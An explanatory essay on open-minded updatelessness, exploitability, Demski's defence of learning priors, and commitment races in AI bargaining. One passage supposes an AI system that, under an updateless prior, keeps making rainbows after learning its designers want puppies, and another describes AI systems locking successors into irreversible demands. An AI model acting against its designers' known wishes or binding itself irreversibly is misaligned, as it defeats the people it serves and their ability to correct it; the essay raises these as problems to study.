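In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers that its original list of possibilities was incomplete. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first and bases its choice on how it knows Alice would respond to each move. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

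If Alice's policy is to swerve when she sees a dare, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare no matter what she sees, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. So she commits to daring.

Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy", meaning only that they dare regardless of Alice's policy. They may have predicted her wrongly, or have committed to a principle of fairness she doesn't know about. If Alice assigns probability *p* to facing such a predictor, always daring is worth −10*p* to her. Swerving in response to a dare is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then dare. Always daring is therefore the better policy only if *p* is below 0.1.

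Macé and colleagues focus on the case where Alice has not thought of crazy predictors when she commits, so she is certain that nobody will dare against her. When the predictor does dare, she cannot use Bayes' rule to update, because this was impossible under her only hypothesis. The surprise makes her think of crazy predictors, and she has to decide what to do about her commitment.

A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery and dares as planned. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given crazy predictors at the start if she had been aware of them. She then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as her earlier actions allow. If the probability is 0.2, she swerves, because the expected value of daring is −2 and that of swerving is −1. If it is 0.05, she dares, because the expected value of daring rises to −0.5.

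The dare only prompts the open-minded Alice to extend her list; she does not treat it as evidence about which kind of predictor she is facing. An agent that chose the best reply to what it saw would swerve at every dare, and normal predictors would exploit that. The table gives the average payoffs of all three agents, assuming that the open-minded Alice's revised prior matches the true share of crazy predictors.

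| | 5% of predictors are crazy | 20% of predictors are crazy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | −0.5 | −2 |
| Open-minded | −0.5 | −1 |
| Swerves at every dare | −1 | −1 |

The closed-minded and open-minded agents act differently only when the revised probability is above 0.1. The open-minded Alice then loses 1 against a normal predictor, which would have swerved if she were closed-minded. Against a crazy predictor, she still loses only 1, while the closed-minded Alice loses 10. If the closed-minded Alice sees a predictor dare, she is certain to crash, because only a crazy predictor would dare against her.

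A catch-all could have made Alice more careful at the start. If she had given a probability of more than 0.1 to opponents who would dare for some reason she had not thought of, she would not have committed to daring. But this only reduces the risk of a bad commitment. With a smaller catch-all, she would still have committed, and when she later thought of crazy predictors, she would still have had to decide whether to revise her plan.

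### Exploiting an agent that revises

If normal predictors know that Alice will revise her prior and swerve, they will dare so that she does. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent can gain by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than under its old policy. They describe a compromise agent, which revises its policy unless this would make it exploitable. In this game the compromise agent keeps daring, so with 20% crazy predictors it averages −2, like the closed-minded one. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They think following the best policy matters more.

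They argue that an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start, and had given them a probability of 0.2, would also have chosen to swerve at a dare. Normal predictors would have taken advantage of her in the same way. She loses 1 to them because she swerves to avoid crashing with crazy ones, and learning of the danger late does not increase that loss.

This is a good reply if opponents cannot influence the probability Alice arrives at. A normal predictor can make her think of crazy predictors, but cannot change how common they were to begin with. If she bases her estimate on how predictors come to exist and which kinds survive, a bluff works only when crazy predictors are fairly common. But if she divides her probability evenly among the hypotheses she can think of, a single dare can raise the probability she gives to crazy predictors to one half. Any opponent who can invent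 an alarming new type can then make her swerve, and agents will race to surprise each other with strange commitments. A predictor who knows of two possibilities that Alice has missed may also reveal only the one that would make her swerve.

### What the prior should have been

Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could adopt general principles for assigning probabilities and reapply them each time its awareness grows, but they do not say how Alice should work out the prior she should have had. Reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses, doesn't help, because Alice had only one. Dividing probability evenly among the hypotheses gives crazy predictors a probability of one half, or two thirds if she counts those who make mistakes separately from those who refuse to yield.

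Macé and colleagues mention that she could instead respond to the surprise by doubting her senses and suspecting that the predictor really swerved. If that were the only explanation she thought of, she would have no reason to swerve. So her choice can depend on which explanation occurs to her. In this game, at least, she only needs to judge whether the probability of a crazy predictor is above or below 0.1.

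Mathematical facts are harder. An agent may think of a theorem for the first time and see its proof almost at once. An open-minded agent then has to judge how probable the theorem should have seemed before it knew the proof, and there is no generally accepted way to do this. Macé and colleagues leave this problem aside. The problem affects any theory that needs prior probabilities for mathematical statements, so it is not a reason to prefer closed-mindedness. A closed-minded agent can also be left without guidance, for instance if it discovers a rule that forbids the action it had planned.

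An open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: revising plans takes computing power, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, and other agents may respond better to a fixed plan because they can simulate it more easily. The last reason restores the incentive to commit early.

### Demski's defence

Demski defends open-mindedness on the grounds that ordinary updateless agents can fail to learn. Suppose Omega comes back every week for another $100 because the same coin toss landed tails, and would have given you $10,000 every week if it had landed heads. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many people who would pay the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

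An unreasonable prior can cause similar trouble. Suppose an agent initially assigns a probability of one half to being in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega's request on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent refuses on Earth, even after learning that it is on Earth and will never get the reward. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, and a broad prior will include many strange possibilities like this one. Some may reward the opposite behaviour, but there is no reason to expect them all to cancel out.

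One reply is that updateless agents can learn, because their plans can depend on what they observe. Suppose an AI system thinks its designers are equally likely to want puppies or rainbows. Making puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies, and making rainbows is worth 100 if they want rainbows. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, while finding out what they want and acting on it has an expected value of 95, so an updateless system would choose to find out.

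Demski answers that some hypotheses also assign value to what happens in possible worlds other than the real one. If both hypotheses do this, always making rainbows is worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and nothing under the other, or 100 on average. Finding out first is still worth 95. So the system would make rainbows even after learning that its designers want puppies.

Demski's solution is to let an agent learn which prior is correct while remaining updateless about other things, such as the toss of a fair coin. Suppose designers have narrowed an AI system's correct prior down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic. They would want the system to find out which is correct rather than act forever on a mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors. Demski is unsure, though, exactly what an agent should learn from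 and what it should be updateless about.

One rough idea is to treat the two results of the coin toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will make five visits. You choose how often to pay by maximising the product of your final wealth on heads and on tails. Paying twice leaves you with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times leaves you with $30,500 and $200, a product of 6.1 million, so you pay twice and then stop.

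Alice's prior leaves out a possibility that matters, while the lizard prior gives too much weight to one that doesn't. A closed-minded agent cannot correct either mistake. Open-mindedness as Macé and colleagues define it corrects Alice's, but correcting the lizard prior also requires the agent to revise its principles for setting priors, which Macé and colleagues mention as an extension.

### Two updateless agents can still crash

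Updatelessness prevents conflict between an agent's earlier plans and its later choices, but it does not prevent conflict with other agents. If two updateless drivers each initially think the other will probably swerve, both may commit to not swerving. Each would benefit from learning about the other's commitment before making its own, but an agent that responds to such information lets its opponent influence it. The agent cannot avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned.

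Defenders of updatelessness can reply that an agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. That is true if the earlier self had a plan for everything the agent might learn, but an agent that has not conceived of every possibility cannot have such a plan. Open-mindedness gives it a way to extend the plan, but two open-minded agents may still arrive at priors under which both dare.

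### AI systems that bind themselves

In a 2020 agenda, Clifton pointed out that a rational agent may hesitate to bind itself to a policy if it suspects that its model of the situation is misspecified. Clifton knew of no decision theory that let an agent add hypotheses later, and suggested starting from existing work on choice without precise probabilities. Macé and colleagues' proposal fills part of this gap.

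AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot, for example by creating a successor bound to instructions that others can inspect. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. They could instead agree to withdraw their demands if these proved incompatible. But a system known to back down in this case gives the other a reason to demand more.

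DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for partial commitments. For instance, a system might rule out accepting less than half and leave the rest of its strategy open until it has learned more. It might also refuse to look at the other side's commitments for a while, to show that they cannot influence it. This is risky because the other side might do the same.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni explains why a system might prefer not to look at another's program before committing. Suppose A has registered its bargaining program on a server that B can inspect, and the program demands more if B looks before committing. Suppose, for illustration, that B gets 40 if it looks first and gives way. If B instead commits to demanding 60 without looking, it gets 60 if the demands are compatible and nothing if they are not. B does better on average by not looking if the probability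 of incompatible demands is below one third.

DiGiovanni doubts that AI systems will predict each other well enough to avoid such conflicts. Records of their past behaviour may come from situations with much lower stakes, and the systems may have changed their views about other agents since. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict each other by playing the same game many times, but two AI systems may have only one important negotiation. Similar systems might predict each other by introspection, but sharing a decision theory is not enough, since they may model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

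DiGiovanni also warns against assuming that an agent should always avoid exploitation, citing an example from Macé and colleagues in which avoiding it conflicts with choosing the best policy in advance. An agent should instead work out how others are likely to respond to each commitment and what would follow.

The "safe Pareto improvements" in the agenda's title are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. One example is to replace a real conflict with a simulated one. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each country's payoff by 20. The expected payoffs from war are 40 for the first country and 20 for the second. If they instead let a simulator that both trust decide who gets the territory, the expected payoffs are 60 and 40. Neither country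 has to foresee the other's demands or agree with it about what is fair.

The main difficulty is that less harmful conflict may encourage both sides to demand more. Before taking part, each would therefore want assurance that the other will not raise its demands in response. Hasty commitments could also rule out such agreements, for instance if a system has already bound itself to ignore all offers. The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether information about safe Pareto improvements helps. DiGiovanni reports that, in the Center's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

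Waiting can also mean missing a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. For example, two companies that do not know which of them will develop a valuable technology first might both prefer to agree now to share the profits. Once one has succeeded, it has no reason to share. They could allow changes to the agreement only if both consent, so that neither could use a new discovery to force a change on the other. But if one company turned out to benefit from something they had both overlooked, it could refuse to reopen the deal.
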